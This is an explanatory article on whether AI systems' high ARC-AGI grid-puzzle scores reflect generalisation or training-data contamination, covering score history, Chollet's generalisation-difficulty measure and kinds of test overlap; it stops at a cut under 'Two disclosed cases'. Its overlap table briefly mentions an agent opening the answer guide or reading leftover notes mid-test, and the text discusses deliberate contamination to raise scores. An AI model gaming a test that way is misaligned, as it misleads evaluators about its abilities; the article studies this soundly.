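# Telling generalisation from training-data contamination when AI agents solve new grid puzzles

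## Grid puzzles and what a high score is taken to show

A grid puzzle is a reasoning task that uses cells of colours or symbols. The solver sees a few examples in which an input grid turns into an output grid, works out the rule, and applies it to a new input. Researchers use such puzzles to test whether an AI system can solve a problem it has not met before. The best known belong to ARC-AGI, a series of three benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems) from the AI researcher François Chollet and the ARC Prize Foundation (ARC Prize), which he co-founded. By late 2026 the strongest AI models solved nearly all of these puzzles. It is still disputed whether they worked out the rules or drew on training that had included the same puzzles or very similar ones.

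### A puzzle worked through

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* contains an example with 2×2 grids. Here, 0 stands for black, 1 for blue, 4 for yellow, 6 for magenta and 8 for light blue.

| | Input grid | Output grid |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | blue cell at top left, the rest black | all four cells blue |
| Example 2 | yellow cell at bottom left, the rest black | all four cells yellow |
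| Example 3 | magenta cell at bottom left, the rest black | all four cells magenta |
| Test | light blue cell at bottom right, the rest black | for the solver to supply |

A person would normally look at a picture of this. The native form of the puzzle is a text file of integers, one list for each row of a grid. Without the brackets and commas, and with the answer filled in, it looks like this:

```
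             input     output
Example 1    1 0       1 1
             0 0       1 1

Example 2    0 0       4 4
             4 0       4 4

Example 3    0 0       6 6
             6 0       6 6

Test         0 0       8 8
             0 8       8 8
```

Each input has one coloured cell on a black background, and each output fills the whole grid with that colour. Applying this rule gives four light blue cells.

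Even here the test goes a little beyond the examples. It uses light blue, which none of the examples contain, and its coloured cell is on the right, while in all three examples it is in the left column. A solver using the rule "spread the colour found in the left column" would get every example right but fail the test. The rule "replace every cell with the largest number in the grid" also fits every example and gives the right answer, though few people would describe the puzzle that way, so a correct grid does not show which rule the solver used.

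### The formats

ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, and ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, share this format on a larger scale. A grid can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell takes one of ten values. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARC Prize 2025* that a task has at least two example pairs, with a median of three, and that the solver gets two attempts at each test input. The solver must also decide the output grid's size, and one wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong.

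People wrote all the tasks by hand, and each has its own underlying logic. A single idea, such as "objects fall down", is often enough to solve an ARC-AGI-1 task. ARC-AGI-2 tasks tend to combine several. In one, the solver must crop the grid to a framed area, rescale the coloured objects, and put each into the hole that matches its shape.

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces the fixed examples with games. In the design described in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the player sees a frame, a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, takes one action, and then sees the next frame. Depending on the game, it can press one of five keys, undo its last move, or click on a cell. Each game has several levels. The first is easy and shows how the game works, and later ones require the player to combine what it has learned.

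Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The foundation's published standard prompt for testing models essentially tells them that they are playing a game, and to try to win and reply with their next action. The player has to experiment to find out which things on the screen move, how they affect one another, and what counts as winning. Its score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people playing the game for the first time. The foundation squares the ratio of human actions to the player's actions, so a player that takes 100 actions on a level that people finish in 10 scores 1% on that level.

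### Models, agents and what they start with

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights, and the training data is all the material used to do this, including web pages, books, computer code, and in some cases puzzles that people or other programs have written. Most of the systems with high ARC-AGI scores are large language models, which take in and produce text, so a grid can be given to them as rows of digits.

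An agent is a model that works in steps, using the result of each action to choose the next. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system for fixed grids, built from an open model running without internet access. Several agents separately write and test programs that turn the input grids into the output grids, and another component inspects the solutions and revises the candidate answers. For the two-by-two puzzle, such a program would find the one nonzero number and write it into every cell. The agent could test the program on the three examples before applying it to the fourth input. The system scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2.

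A model's harness, the software that supplies its prompt, memory and tools, can greatly affect its score. Chollet and colleagues checked a harness from the company Poetiq that had Google's Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly propose and correct solutions. The model's ARC-AGI-2 score rose from 31% to 54%, while the cost per task rose from $0.81 to $31. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses for the same model, one that carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep and another that also preserves its hidden reasoning between turns. A score therefore reflects both the model and its harness, and a designer who knows the puzzles can build some of that knowledge into the harness.

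Evaluators try to limit such preparation with a held-out set of test puzzles, which they keep from developers and out of training data. The two-by-two puzzle could not be used in a held-out set because anyone can read its answer in the guide.

No solver starts from nothing, however. To see "one coloured cell on a black ground" at all, it has to treat the black as background and the coloured cell as a thing. The designers of ARC-AGI try to restrict what a solver needs to ideas of this elementary sort, which they call core knowledge priors. Research on child development by Elizabeth Spelke and others lies behind the term, and Chollet and colleagues put the age at which children acquire these ideas at typically under four. They include:

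- objects, which hold together and persist when something covers them
- simple geometry, such as symmetry, rotation, and the difference between inside and outside
- counting and comparing small numbers
- agency, the idea that some things act with a purpose

The games in ARC-AGI-3 also draw on basic physics, such as gravity and bouncing. They leave out letters, numerals, and conventions like green for "go".

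ARC Prize argues that if a puzzle needed specialist knowledge, a good score might only measure how cleverly a developer had built that knowledge into the system. Restricting puzzles to priors that everybody shares means people and machines start from roughly the same place. The match is only rough because a language model has also read an enormous amount that no four-year-old has.

### Two explanations of a correct answer

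Suppose a model returns four light blue cells. It may have inferred the rule by comparing the three examples, finding what they had in common and ruling out the idea about the left column, then applied the rule to a colour and a position that were not in the examples. Generalisation is success on puzzles that differ from those the system or its designers had seen, and ARC-AGI is designed to measure it.

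Alternatively, training may have already supplied all or most of the answer. The puzzle and its solution are on a public web page. A model that trained on that page could produce the four eights the way a person completes a familiar proverb, which is called memorisation. The model might also have seen close relatives of the puzzle, such as the same grids in red and green, a three-by-three version, or ten thousand computer-made puzzles in which one cell's colour fills the grid. It would then only need to recognise the type and put in the new colour. Evaluators use the term contamination when overlap between training material and a test raises a score without raising the ability the test should measure.

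Either way the output is the same four eights, and exact-match scoring gives full marks for them.

The explanations are not always clearly distinct. A model that has practised on ten thousand colour-filling puzzles has learned a real skill, and it may well solve the next one without having stored its answer. But that would not show that it can find a kind of rule it has never practised.

Chollet designed ARC-AGI-1 with this problem in mind. Every task has its own rule, so a stored answer to one should not help with another. Each task also provides only a few examples, so a system cannot learn the rule by training on thousands of examples, as is usual in machine learning.

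### How the scores rose

The design held up well for about five years. The first public competition, in 2020, drew 913 teams, and the winner solved about 20% of the hidden tasks with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. But *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of the hidden tasks in that competition were solved by at least one team, mostly with variations on brute-force search. So nearly half the test may have been solvable by methods that need little of the abstract reasoning it was meant to measure.

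Between 2020 and early 2024 developers scaled up language models by a factor of more than 10,000, yet the best ARC-AGI-1 scores stayed around 34%. In the 2024 competition the winning team reached 53.5% with test-time training, which updates a model's weights on the example pairs of the test puzzle before the model answers. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3-preview, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, scored 76% at an estimated $200 per task and 88% at an estimated $20,000. Two people who tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%.

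Scores fell back almost to zero on ARC-AGI-2. In May 2025 the publicly released o3, at its medium setting, solved 53% of ARC-AGI-1 and 3% of ARC-AGI-2, and no other model in Chollet and colleagues' comparison did better on the new test. At least two testers from the general public had solved each task, but the tasks were not easy for everyone, as testers got 66% of the test grids they attempted right.

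Models reached high scores much faster on the second benchmark than on the first. In December 2025, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%. Six months later, another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, scored 89.2%. The last two rows below come from *Results*, ARC Prize's table of model scores, and the rows above them give the earlier history.

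| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Competition winner | 20% | – |
| Early 2024 | Best systems | about 34% | – |
| Late 2024 | Competition winner | 53.5% | – |
| December 2024 | o3-preview, high compute | 88% | – |
| May 2025 | o3, medium | 53% | 3% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 37.6% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% | 89.2% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% |
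| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% |

The competition scores and the companies' scores come from different hidden sets, so small differences between them mean little, but the rise in scores is far too large for this to matter. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 94.2% on ARC-AGI-2, and ARC-AGI-1 no longer separates the leading models.

Weaker models still score low. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which ARC Prize listed in October 2026, scored 22.7% and 1.9%. But small teams have caught up with the large companies. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on private ARC-AGI-2 tasks in the December 2026 competition results. The best, Yi-Chia Chen's, reached 91.25% with a system that can run offline. The winning score a year earlier was 24.03%.

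### What people use the score for

People care about scores on grid puzzles because they use them to predict how a system will behave on problems nobody has prepared it for, not because the completed grids are useful. In 2025 four leading companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI) gave ARC-AGI results in their model cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks. Press reports encourage the same reading of the scores. Faisal, for instance, calls ARC-AGI "a measure of general reasoning rather than memorised knowledge". That fairly describes the benchmark's aim, but whether a particular score measures general reasoning depends on how the system arrived at its answers.

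A high score earned through memorisation does not predict how a model will do on new puzzles. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, such a model usually does well during development because the test resembles its training data, then does poorly on new data in real use, often to its developers' surprise. Something similar has happened with ARC-AGI. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reported Poetiq's observation that many language models did significantly worse on unpublished puzzles than on public ones, with contamination as the likely cause.

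The o3 model's score fell from 53% on ARC-AGI-1 to 3% on ARC-AGI-2, so a respectable score on the first test predicted almost nothing about the second, even though both use the same format and core knowledge. But ARC-AGI-2 was also harder for people, who took 2.7 minutes per task on average and could often solve the older tasks almost at once. The drop alone therefore can't show how much of o3's decline came from unfamiliar tasks and how much from harder ones.

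The foundation credits reasoning models with a real but limited ability to adapt to new tasks. It also believes that the leading models had trained, by accident or design, on so many puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-1 and 2 that they needed to adapt much less when tested. The foundation wrote this in April 2026, when the same companies' models scored 0.5% or less on ARC-AGI-3. By September, a model from one of those companies scored close to 100%.

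Generalisation, where it occurs, is also limited in range. ARC Prize welcomed that September result as meaningful progress, but pointed out that its games are closed and deterministic, have fixed goals, and do not represent the complexity of the real world. If a model has truly worked out the rules of an unfamiliar game, there is good reason to expect it to succeed at another game of that sort, but less reason to expect it to succeed at a problem that has no fixed rules to find.

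## What makes a puzzle new to a system

A puzzle can be new to some solvers but not others, so evaluators have to decide whose experience counts. Most work on ARC-AGI starts from *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), which introduced the first benchmark. Chollet defines generalisation as the ability to handle situations that differ from those encountered before, and points out that "encountered" is ambiguous.

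An image classifier trained on a thousand labelled pictures shows what Chollet calls system-centric generalisation if it does well on other pictures, because those pictures are new to it. But the engineer who built it may have studied similar pictures beforehand and written useful rules into the program. Developer-aware generalisation is stricter because the situation must be new to both the system and its developers.

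In the 1960s, T. G. Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric-analogy questions like those in intelligence tests for people. A developer who can see such questions in advance can work out a method for solving them and code it. Chollet argues that the developer has then solved the problem and the program only carries out the solution.

The official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard uses the stricter standard and covers only models that nobody has specially prepared for the games. To test the effect of preparation, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried the harnesses on the full public set. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that one harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87, but left it at 0% on another game, BP35. The foundation concludes that hand-built strategies do not carry over from games their designers have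 seen to games they haven't. These two results don't fully support that conclusion, since neither game was among the three the researchers worked from. They do show that human advice can raise a model's score on a particular game from zero to nearly full marks.

### Degrees of generalisation

Chollet also distinguishes four degrees of generalisation, according to how far a system can go beyond what it and its creators prepared for.

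| Degree | What the system can handle | Chollet's example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Cases its designer has already covered completely | A noughts-and-crosses program that works through every possible board |
| Local | New cases from a known range, after many examples | A classifier that tells unseen cats from unseen dogs |
| Broad | A wide category of tasks, including some its creators could not foresee | A robot that can make coffee in a kitchen it has never entered |
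| Extreme | Entirely new tasks in many domains, with only abstract links to past ones | Humans |

ARC-AGI-1 was meant to test broad generalisation, whereas a new level of a familiar game usually tests only local generalisation. Chollet gives the example of CoinRun, a video game for testing learning agents. A program generates its levels, and developers can run that program themselves, so they know what will vary and can produce as much practice material as they like.

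Local generalisation can produce very high scores. A lookup table could store game situations, each with a good action, and respond to a new situation by copying the action from the most similar stored one. With enough entries it could play any video game, though adding entries never improves its ability to generalise. Dense sampling relies on the same idea. It means training a system on so many examples that most new cases lie close to one already seen. OpenAI Five, a system for the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of the public being allowed to play against it, people who were not champions found strategies that reliably beat it.

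### Generalisation difficulty

Chollet's paper also proposes a way to measure novelty using algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data on a fixed kind of computer. A very short program can print a million zeros, so their complexity is low. A million random digits have high complexity because a program can do little better than list them.

Programs are data too, so the same idea can measure how much one program reveals about another. If a solver already has program A and needs program B, the relevant quantity is the length of the shortest extra program that turns A into B. Generalisation difficulty, GD, applies this to training and testing:

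```
         H(Sol | TrainSol)
GD  =  ---------------------
              H(Sol)
```

- *Sol* is the shortest program that reaches a chosen level of skill on the test.
- *TrainSol* is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training situations.
- *H(Sol)* is the algorithmic complexity of *Sol*.
- *H(Sol | TrainSol)* is the length of the shortest program that produces *Sol* when *TrainSol* is available for free.

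The full notation for GD also includes the task, the skill threshold, and the curriculum (the sequence of situations and feedback the system receives in training).

The result lies between 0 and 1. If the test solution takes 400 bits to write, and 100 bits are enough to convert the training solution into it, the difficulty is 0.25. The formula gives the fraction of the test solution that the training solution leaves unexplained, although Chollet's prose definition describes GD as the fraction "explained". Chollet must have intended the formula, because he later assigns a difficulty of zero to any task whose training solution already works on the test.

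The shortest program that fits the training data can fail on new data. Suppose a program has to label points on a line as true or false, and its training data are −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true). A very short rule that labels a point true if it is above zero fits both, but it mislabels the test point −0.1, whose correct label is true. A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right, because it keeps information that the short rule discards.

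The two-by-two colouring puzzle has some generalisation difficulty if its shortest training solution is the left-column rule, which fails the test, and zero if that solution is the largest-number rule, which passes.

None of this accounts for what the solver knew beforehand. Chollet therefore gives a developer-aware version, which also makes the system's initial state, *IS₀*, available for free:

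```
                        H(Sol | TrainSol, IS₀)
Developer-aware GD  =  ------------------------
                                H(Sol)
```

When a language model faces a puzzle at test time, it is natural to count its trained weights and its harness as part of the initial state. If the weights already contain the solution, the extra program only has to retrieve it, and the difficulty falls almost to zero. Contamination can therefore make a puzzle easy in this sense without any change to its grids. The model may still fail, because the formula is based on the shortest possible program that could extract the solution from the weights, and the model itself may be unable to extract it.

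### Why nobody can compute it exactly

No general method can find the shortest program for every output. A search could run every program up to a certain length and keep the shortest that works, but some programs never stop, and no general method can identify all of them in advance. A short program that has run for a week might print the right output tomorrow or run forever, so the search can't rule it out.

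*How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (Vitányi, 2020) proves formally that algorithmic complexity, also called Kolmogorov complexity, cannot be computed. An estimate can approach the length of the shortest program from above, by running all candidate programs for longer and longer and recording the shortest one that has worked so far. The estimate eventually reaches the right value, but in general nobody can tell when it has, and no method approaches the value from below. Generalisation difficulty divides one such length by another, so if both estimates may be too high, their ratio may be too high or too low.

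Another problem is that algorithmic complexity is the same on every suitable computer only up to a constant, because one computer may need extra code to imitate another. The constant hardly matters for a program of a million bits, but it can determine which of two one-line rules counts as simpler. In a programming language with a built-in command for the largest number in a grid, the largest-number solution to the colouring puzzle would be shorter, while in another language the left-column rule might be shorter. Vitányi similarly criticises a popular estimation method for reporting complexities below about 20 bits while ignoring a constant much larger than 100.

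Researchers have tried to approximate novelty with measures they can calculate. *Towards A Measure Of General Machine Intelligence* (2021) uses a "domain distance" between a new task and the tasks in a system's training curriculum. A distance of zero means that the task is in the training set, so the system does not need to generalise. Evaluators must know what the system trained on to use this measure, and outsiders seldom know that for a commercial model. *Representation Edit Distance as a Measure of Novelty* (2021) approximates how much an agent's internal model must change to cope with something new.

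ARC-AGI-1 was released without a measurement of its generalisation difficulty. Chollet listed this among its weaknesses and planned to estimate each task's difficulty from how well people did on it. Those estimates would be useful, but people can fail a puzzle because it is long or fiddly, not only because it is new.

### The program-length test in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 uses a rougher, more practical test. Each game is meant to differ from existing video games and from the other games in the benchmark. Two games in the benchmark are considered probably too alike if a single program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than their separate solutions joined together.

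Suppose the solutions to two games take 400 lines each, or 800 together. The limit is then 400 lines. If someone writes a joint program of 390 lines, it is 51% shorter than the pair, so the games fail the test. If the best joint program takes 700 lines, it is only 12.5% shorter, so they pass.

The threshold is more lenient than it may appear. A program that solves both games also solves each of them, so it can't be shorter than the shortest possible solution to either. The 390-line program would therefore mean that neither 400-line program was as short as possible. If designers always had the shortest solutions, a pair could fail only when one program of the same length solved both games. Real programs are somewhat longer than they need to be, so other similar pairs can also fail.

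Two games can pass the test even when their solutions share a lot of code. Suppose each game takes 400 lines to solve separately, but a joint program needs only 100 lines beyond the first solution. At 500 lines, the joint program is 37.5% shorter than the two separate solutions combined, so the games pass, even though the first solution already supplies three quarters of the second. Chollet's paper has a version of generalisation difficulty for going from one task to another, which would be 100/400, or 0.25, with line counts standing in for algorithmic complexity. The test is useful for removing near-duplicates, and the foundation describes it only as a practical check.

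It also compares games with each other, not with a model's training data. Two games could have nothing in common and still both be familiar to the model.

### Four hard cases

Recolouring a puzzle makes very little of it new. There are about 3.6 million ways to rearrange ten colours, so specifying one takes about 22 bits, which is small compared with a program several hundred bits long. Some recolourings still break some programs. In the colouring puzzle, swapping red for green doesn't affect a program that reads the colour from the input. Swapping black for red makes the background nonzero, which breaks programs that look for the one nonzero number and programs that fill the grid with the largest number. A program that looks for the odd cell out still works. A solver that had stored only the finished grid would fail on the recoloured puzzle, which is why evaluators use altered puzzles as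 experiments.

**Applying a known rule to a larger grid** shows local generalisation at most. A program that loops over however many cells it finds needs no new code to go from a two-by-two grid to a thirty-by-thirty one, while a program that names the four cells one by one has to be rewritten. Chollet gave a comparable example from outside grid puzzles in a June 2024 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. He said that language models of the time could handle a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet, when the shift was three or five, values common in online examples, but failed when it was nine. A solver with the general rule could handle any shift. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 tried to avoid games that only make a single mechanic bigger or harder.

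A puzzle that combines known rules can seem new even when Chollet's measure, generalisation difficulty, rates it as not very new. Suppose a solver has 100 stored operations, such as cropping a grid or reflecting a shape. Specifying a sequence of two operations takes about 13 bits, and specifying a sequence of five takes about 33. Neither sequence is very new to this solver by Chollet's measure, which counts the missing information but not the work of finding it. But there are 10,000 possible two-step sequences and 10 billion five-step ones, so an extra 20 bits makes the search a million times larger.

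Chollet told Patel that building a new program from pieces of old ones is "dramatically harder" than fetching a stored program, and treated it as the ability language models lacked. A solver that combines two rules correctly has done more than recall an answer, but it may have found the combination by trying thousands of sequences, as the winner of the 2020 competition did, rather than by reasoning.

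A puzzle can have a new rule in a familiar format, as Chollet and colleagues intend for every task in ARC-AGI-1 and 2. Knowing the format helps a solver read the puzzle, but the solver still has to work out the rule. Vakde observes in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that every concept needed for the evaluation puzzles already appears in the training puzzles. A new rule is then a new arrangement of familiar concepts, and it differs only in degree from a combination of two known rules.

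### Experience and the case for measuring efficiency

If new rules always consist of old parts, success may always depend on earlier experience. Patel raised this with Chollet, arguing that people spend years on arithmetic and algebra drills before they can do calculus, yet nobody says that a child who can solve any algebra problem has "memorised algebra". Patel asked why it should be called memorisation when a model does the same after a lot of training, and why a task had to be outside a model's training at all if the model could train on everything.

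Chollet conceded much of this, agreeing that reasoning needs building blocks from memory and that people always combine reasoning with memory. But Chollet did not accept that training could cover everything, because the world keeps changing and the range of possible tasks is endless. A system that only reuses stored solutions will eventually meet a task for which it has no stored solution.

The disagreement is harder to settle in a particular case. Patel brought up Google's Gemini 1.5, which had learned from a grammar book and a dictionary in its prompt to translate a language with fewer than 200 speakers. Chollet assumed that the model had found a suitable template in its training data. Perhaps it had, but one could explain almost any success that way. Chollet's better argument was that models failed at ARC puzzles, which needed very little knowledge. The best models have since scored 98.5%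 on ARC-AGI-1, so that argument no longer holds. In the same interview, Chollet said that a score of 80% would quite possibly put language models on track for general intelligence, but he wanted to see it from a model whose training had not tried to anticipate the test.

Chollet's 2019 paper has a more general reply to the objection. It accepts that every solver starts with something, and asks how much skill the solver gets out of it. In outline, each task contributes this much to a system's measured intelligence:

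```
skill × generalisation difficulty
---------------------------------
      priors + experience
```

The full formula averages this over many tasks and weights each task by how much the evaluator values it. "Priors" means the share of the solution that the system's initial state already supplies. "Experience" means the relevant new information the system receives during training. If a fast learner masters a task in 10 steps of a 100-step course, only those 10 count as experience. A learner that needs all 100 has used more experience to reach the same skill. The drilling that Patel mentioned would also count as experience, for both people and models.

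Not everyone accepts Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about the proposal, one speaker doubts that so broad a notion reduces to this efficiency but agrees that the efficiency is one sign of intelligence. That narrower claim is enough to treat the same puzzle score as more impressive when the system had less help.

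Two small systems illustrate the difference between relying on experience and relying on priors. Vakde's model gets its skill from a small amount of experience. Vakde trained it from scratch on about 1,000 ARC puzzles, including the example pairs of the test puzzles but not their answers. Training took an hour and a half on one graphics card, and the model scored 44% on the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set. Case and Danger's program, described in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), depends much more on priors. It has no neural network and searches for short rules using pattern-matchers with built-in core knowledge. It scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 set. Both systems score far below the leading language models, which have had vastly more training data. Nobody has the figures needed to calculate which of the three would score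 highest under Chollet's formula.

*On the Measure of Intelligence*, by François Chollet, calls it generally impractical to measure a system's prior knowledge in full, and recommends comparing only systems that start with similar priors. ARC-AGI-3 measures one part of experience directly by counting the actions a system takes in a game. ARC Prize found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The count begins with the first frame of the game, so it leaves out everything the model had learned in training.

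## How training material can overlap with a test

A solver may start a puzzle with anything from the finished answer to a general familiarity with coloured grids. The table below lists the main possibilities for the two-by-two colouring puzzle, in which one coloured cell fills the grid, roughly in order from the closest training overlap to the most distant. The last two entries are kinds of help that don't come from training.

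| Overlap | What it could look like for the colouring puzzle |
|---|---|
| The puzzle with its answer | Training includes the guide's web page, with the four light blue cells filled in |
| The puzzle without its answer | Training includes the three examples and the test input, but not the test output |
| A near copy | Training includes the same puzzle turned upside down, with red in place of blue |
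| Familiarity with the format | Training includes other ARC puzzles, so the model knows that 8 means light blue and that it must return a whole grid |
| Dense sampling | Training includes many thousands of generated puzzles in which one cell's colour spreads through a grid |
| Designers' knowledge in a harness | The prompt advises the model to look for an odd cell and try filling the grid with its colour |
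| An answer found during the test | The agent opens the guide in a browser, or reads notes left over from an earlier attempt |

### Copies, near copies and the format

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) lists four ways for test items to get into training data. A web crawler may collect the benchmark's own files, or it may collect blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the solutions. Someone may include similar questions in a fine-tuning set, a smaller collection used to adjust a model after its main training. Or a developer may add test items on purpose to get a better score. Reddy and Karmakar studied multiple-choice questions, but public grid puzzles can leak in the same ways.

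Seeing a test puzzle without its answer helps a model less than seeing both, and some accepted methods rely on the puzzle alone. One is test-time training, which uses the puzzle's solved examples and never needs the test answer. For the colouring puzzle, a system could hide the output of the magenta example and train the model to predict it from the blue and yellow ones. It could then do the same with each of the others, and add recoloured and rotated versions as extra training data.

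Such systems differ a lot in how much training they get beforehand. McGovern, in *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025), trained a small model on 1,280 public puzzles and then fine-tuned it on the competition's puzzles. CompressARC, which Liao and Gu describe in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025), starts from random weights and trains only on the puzzle it is solving. Chollet and colleagues report that it has just 76,000 weights and solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle. Since CompressARC has no earlier training, memorised puzzles from such training cannot explain that score.

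The same material is more worrying if a developer has it long before the test. When ARC Prize tests a commercial model on its semi-private puzzles, the developer's computers receive the examples and the test inputs. A developer that kept them could work out the answers and train its next model on the solved puzzles. ARC Prize describes the risk of a leak as small.

Near copies are hard to find by searching for matching text. Reddy and Karmakar point out that developers who use this method to remove test questions from training data can miss paraphrases, and a grid puzzle is even easier to disguise than a sentence. The colouring puzzle uses five of the ten colours and has eight possible orientations, so recolouring, turning and flipping it gives 241,920 versions of the same puzzle, and a search for the original digits would find only one of them.

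A better check ignores differences in colour and orientation. Nguyen and Trinh (2026) report in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* that such a check found no match between their computer-generated puzzles and 19,721 existing tasks. Even this check would miss a three-by-three version of the colouring puzzle, because it does not ignore differences in grid size.

ARC Prize publishes training puzzles so that solvers can learn the task format and meet all the core knowledge that the hidden puzzles require. But knowing the format also makes the answers a little easier to predict. Nguyen and Trinh found that 69.8% of output grids in the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set have the same shape as their inputs. A model that has learned this can make a good guess at the shape of an answer, though the puzzle's own examples often reveal it anyway.

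### Dense sampling

Dense sampling can help even though every ARC task has its own rule, because a hidden puzzle only has to resemble something the model has seen. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a simple way to do it:

1. A model generates new puzzles of the same kind as the benchmark's.
2. The model tries to solve them and writes out its reasoning.
3. A reliable checker tests the answers.
4. Developers train the model on the reasoning it produced.
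5. The improved model goes back to the first step.

Grid puzzles suit this loop because a computer can mark them. A short program that creates a puzzle can also supply the exact output. A program for "fill the grid with the odd cell's colour" can produce thousands of puzzles and their answers without anyone looking at them. The foundation says the loop can scale to millions of tasks, enough to make adaptation during the test much less necessary, or even unnecessary.

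Nguyen and Trinh tried something like one round of steps 2 to 4 on Qwen3.8-27B, an open reasoning model. They kept 1,036 of the model's reasoning traces whose final grids matched the known outputs, and trained the model on them. They also improved the procedure for running the model. Its score on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles rose from 26.81% to 44.03%, but they attribute most of the gain to the new procedure. We therefore can't infer much from this experiment about what the loop could do with millions of traces.

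ARC Prize wrote in December 2025 that leading reasoning models were overfitting to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 through training of this general kind, "either incidentally or intentionally", and *ARC-AGI-3* repeated the phrase in April 2026. Chollet and colleagues say they cannot tell whether this was intentional or measure how much the training helped. As evidence, they published a trace in which Gemini 3 used ARC's colour code unprompted. The trace suggests that the model had seen ARC data, but it does not show how much or why.

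The overlap could easily have happened by accident, because a company that collects public data on a large scale could end up with a dense sample of ARC puzzles without anyone deciding to target the benchmark. Public generators can produce endless new puzzles from the ARC-AGI-1 training rules. NVARC, a team of two NVIDIA researchers, has put 103,000 synthetic puzzles online, along with 3.2 million altered copies of existing puzzles. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), by ARC Prize, mentions that the organisation posts models' responses to its public puzzles on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data.

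Chollet and colleagues call the result knowledge-dependent overfitting. In ordinary overfitting, a model learns the details of its training examples and does badly on new ones, so a hidden test catches the problem. A model with knowledge-dependent overfitting can pass the hidden test because it has some real ability to adapt and has trained on so much similar material that it only needs to adapt a little. It does worse on puzzles that differ more from the published ones. This kind of overfitting therefore requires both a hidden set that closely resembles the public set and a lot of training on that kind of puzzle.

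### How much a million puzzles can cover

A toy calculation shows when dense sampling might work. Suppose that every rule is a sequence of three operations, chosen from 50 basic ones such as flipping a grid, cropping it or recolouring an object. There are 50 × 50 × 50 = 125,000 such rules. Now generate a million training puzzles, picking the rule for each at random. Each rule comes up eight times on average, and the chance that a particular rule never comes up is:

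```
(1 − 1/125,000)^1,000,000  ≈  e^−8  ≈  0.00034
```

Training therefore misses about 0.03% of the rules, or roughly 42 of them. But the number of rules rises fast as they get longer:

| Operations in each rule | Possible rules | Share covered by a million random puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 125,000 | 99.97% |
| 4 | 6.25 million | 15% |
| 5 | 312.5 million | 0.3% |

Covering the five-operation rules as thoroughly as the three-operation ones would take 2.5 billion puzzles. Based on these figures, a designer could make dense sampling impractical just by making the rules longer.

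However, a model that can adapt doesn't need to have seen the exact rule. Each five-operation rule has 245 neighbours that differ from it in one operation, since any of the five could be replaced by any of 49 others. A million random puzzles will include at least one of these neighbours for about 54% of rules. For any given rule, they will also include an average of about 77 puzzles whose rules differ from it in exactly two operations. A solver that can replace one or two steps of a familiar solution might therefore do well even though its training covered only 0.3% of the rules. The foundation similarly says that benchmarks built to resist memorisation became vulnerable once models could adapt to tasks further from their training.

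In real collections of rules, different programs can do the same thing. Nguyen and Trinh's first set of possible rules had 129,600 programs, close to the size of the three-operation example, and the largest family in their second set had 88.4 million. When they screened 89,600 candidates from the second set, about 39% duplicated the behaviour of another program, counting rotated and reflected behaviour as the same. A family can therefore contain far fewer distinct rules than programs, which makes it easier to cover.

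Training on more synthetic puzzles doesn't help if they are too unlike those in the test. Nguyen and Trinh took the NVARC team's released model, which averaged 28.96% on hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks, and trained it further on 1,920 real puzzles. The average rose to 31.72%. A version trained on those puzzles plus 95,993 synthetic ones scored 28.61%. Scores from identical runs had a standard deviation of about two points, so the synthetic puzzles may not have done harm, but there is no sign that they helped.

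One likely reason is that the synthetic puzzles didn't look much like ARC-AGI-2. Their typical input was about twice as large, and only 10.2% of their outputs had the same shape as the input. The NVARC model had also already trained on more than three million samples, so another hundred thousand may have added little.

### Two disclosed cases

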